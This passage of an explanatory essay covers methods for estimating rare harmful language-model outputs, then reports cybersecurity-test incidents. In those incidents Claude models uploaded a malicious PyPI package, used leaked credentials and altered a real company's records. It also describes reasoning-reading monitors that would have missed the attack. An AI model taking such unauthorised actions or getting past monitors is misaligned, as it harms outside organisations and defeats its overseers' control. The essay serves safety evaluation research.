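Direct sampling also can't confirm the smallest estimates. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply at about five in a trillion, far too low for 10,000 samples to check. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested importance sampling on events whose true probabilities could be established independently, down to one in a billion. Many of these events were the presence of particular tokens in the output. The altered model was a copy of the original with adjusted weights. For GPT-2, a very small model, estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs,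 averaged over events rarer than one in ten million. That is accurate enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million. But these events are much easier to define than harm, and the largest model tested had only 2.6 billion weights.

### A small change in wording

The probability for one prompt may also be a poor guide to the probability for another prompt with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to get around refusals. The estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

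Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the change, so the researchers also checked it directly. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 replies from the original models to the original wording and 100 to the worst rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen. A precise estimate for a single wording could therefore give a developer false confidence about the request as a whole.

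The spread among a few replies would not have predicted these failures. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of ten has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one. Even if a tester knew the exact probabilities, semantic entropy would be only 0.001 nats, compared with 0.69 for a prompt with two equally likely harmless answers. Entropy measures how evenly the replies divide, not how harmful the rare one is. Comparing two models before release has the same weakness, since both will usually refuse.

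Comparing replies is more promising once a harmful reply has appeared. A system could draw a second reply to every prompt and hold back the first if the two differ in meaning. When the first reply is harmful, the second would almost always be a refusal, so the system would catch nearly all the harmful replies. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would also hold back about 50,000 harmless replies in a million queries. If 100 of the million replies were harmful, that would be 500 false alarms for each harmful reply. A slower and more careful judge could then examine the roughly 50,000 replies held back instead of all million.

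Semantic entropy and cross-model disagreement need separate tests on rare, severe failures. Angell and colleagues tested repeated sampling on harmful requests, but they counted harmful replies and did not calculate either score. The AUROCs reported earlier for the two scores come from tasks such as factual questions, arithmetic and translation, where errors are usually much more common than one in 10,000. A score that works well on those tasks may be poor at finding rare harmful replies such as scam emails.

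### Errors by the judge of harm

All of these estimates depend on the judge, and its false alarms matter more as the true probability falls. Suppose one reply in a million is harmful and the judge mislabels one harmless reply in 10,000. The measured rate is then 101 per million, about a hundred times the true rate, and 99% of the flagged replies are harmless. Drawing more samples would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

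In the table of five models, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce at least one "harmful" reply for 63% of requests even if every model always refused. The actual rate was probably lower. If it was the same for every model and request, it was at most about two in 100,000, because only 17.9% of requests to Olmo produced at least one reply judged harmful. Removing that many false alarms would lower the figure for Llama-3.1-8B only from 74% to about 68%. But the rate may well differ between models, since a judge is more likely to misread a half-compliant reply than a flat refusal.

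False alarms can do even more damage in importance sampling. In the example with 500 samples, the altered model gives harmless replies slightly less often than the original does, so each harmless reply has a weight of about 1.25. If the judge mislabels one of them as harmful, the error adds 1.25/500, or 0.0025, to an estimate that should be 0.0001.

People can remove many of these errors by reading the flagged replies, which are usually few. Proving that a judge is reliable enough to work alone is much harder. By the 3/N rule, showing that its false-alarm rate is below one in a million takes about three million harmless replies with no false alarm. The people who label those replies would also have to make almost no mistakes.

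Missed harms lower the estimate. If a judge misses a random 30% of harmful replies, the estimate is 30% too low, which hardly matters when the uncertainty is a factor of ten. But if it misses every instance of one kind of harm, the estimate for that kind is zero, however many samples are taken. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might produce harmful behaviour that escapes detection. Using several judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and leading models often make the same errors.

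### Forecasting the worst prompt

Sampling one prompt repeatedly can't reveal that a different prompt reliably causes a failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem by estimating how often a random prompt would make a particular token a tiny model's most probable next token. They ran about four billion prompts to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

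Importance sampling worked best. It concentrated on prompts that made the target token more likely, then corrected the estimate for that bias. Wu and Hilton also fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated it to the rare output. This was less accurate but didn't require an example of the failure. They compare the problem to a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), also samples in the space of internal activity, partly because text is discrete and hard to change in small steps.

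Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from the worst prompts in an ordinary test. For each prompt, they estimate the probability p of a harmful reply and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a big sample, suggests that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is close to a straight line for high scores:

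ln(share of prompts above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they find the score at which the share equals 1/n and convert that score back to a probability.

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts. The tenth-worst gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the worst once in 1,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by 0.75. Extending the pattern gives:

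| Number of prompts | Probability of harm for the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% |

Small risks can also add up even when no single prompt is likely to cause harm. If each of 500,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is over 99%.

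Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

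Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a program can calculate without sampling. A model could word the same information in many other ways, so these figures understate the risk. In a smaller test that sampled complete replies, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the worst prompt would produce a harmful reply more than half the time. None of the tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and Jones and colleagues could not check a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion, which extrapolates by a factor of a million.

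### When future prompts differ from past ones

The method assumes that test prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, provide some evidence on how well this holds for ordinary use of ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the rate at which it misbehaved as a forecast. After the new model was released, they compared the forecasts with the actual rates.

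Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Differences between the simulated and real software caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the change in users' conversations would have produced errors of at most about 2.5 times, so the assumption held reasonably well from one model to the next. The same automatic grader scored both the simulated and the real replies, so the comparison could not reveal any kind of misbehaviour that the grader always missed.

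Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. They also warn that old conversations may not reveal failures that depend on a new ability or tool.

For less frequent behaviour, the choice of prompts can matter a great deal. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare prompts in stages. They find the prompts with the most extreme replies, generate similar prompts, keep the most extreme of those and repeat. If each stage keeps the top 10%, three stages reach the top 0.1%. As few as 200 replies were enough to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced excessively long outputs. Across the wider set of models, the estimates varied substantially with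 the distribution of prompts, so Eshra and colleagues use them to compare models, not to predict rates among real users.

Working in stages suits the length of a reply, which increases gradually, but both staging and extrapolation may be unsuited to a failure that appears all at once. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers a harmful reply, while every other prompt is nearly safe. A test of 1,000 prompts misses the phrase 98% of the time, and the ten highest scores then come from prompts unrelated to it. Jones and colleagues' line could fit those ten scores perfectly yet greatly underestimate the worst of 100,000 prompts. A Gaussian reservoir model can be wrong in a similar way, since it may match the variogram yet almost never produce a connected path of highly permeable rock.

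Repeated sampling would not flag such a prompt even if a tester happened to try it, because all ten replies would be harmful and their entropy would be close to zero. A second model might refuse, and the disagreement would be a useful warning. But someone has to run both models on that prompt, and the second model must not have learned the same response to the phrase.

### Situations missing from the tests

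In 2026, several Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Their developer, Anthropic, describes four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet.

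In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the real company's user data and altered records.

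In its first report, in July, Anthropic identified three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In August, it found a fourth in transcripts that this review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of those transcripts, which makes the failure look extremely rare.

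But the probability of a failure is the probability of the situation multiplied by the probability of failing in it:

P(failure) = P(situation) × P(failure | situation)

Anthropic recreated the situation with a simulated internet and a task that a model could not complete within its permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and seven other Claude models did so in 12% to 39%. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. If it had, 24 runs would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one severely harmful action, even at the 12% rate.

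The 82% is probably higher than the rate in a fixed environment, because the automatic auditor that ran the simulation was trying to provoke harmful behaviour. The models also took these actions only after describing at least part of the situation as fake, which was correct in the simulation. But the behaviour does not depend on an accidental connection, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

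The investigation also offers a small test of whether disagreement between models can flag real safety failures. Anthropic replayed the transcripts from points just before the harmful actions and let different Claude models choose the next step. At the point where Mythos 5 had decided to upload the malicious package, it held back in only about 23% of replays, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back every time, so comparing their choices would have given a clear warning. In the incident with an unnamed research model, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 almost always went ahead, as the research model did, while two older models held back about 85% of the time. The usefulness of the comparison therefore depended on which models were compared. Anthropic also knew which steps to examine, whereas a live system would have to compare the models' choices over hundreds or thousands of steps and deal with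 the false alarms.

Changing the context revealed more than repeating the same step would have. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that classification in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Comparing the two sets of judgments could reveal biased reasoning, but a system would have to send the evidence to a fresh copy during the task.

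A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may repeat the model's mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the incidents, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Another set of monitors, built to block attempts to leave the test environment, reliably caught the behaviour.

Anthropic has since added misconfigured exercises to its pre-release tests and thinks other gaps probably remain. The new exercises can measure how often a model fails in situations like these, but not how likely it is to fail in a situation nobody has thought to include.
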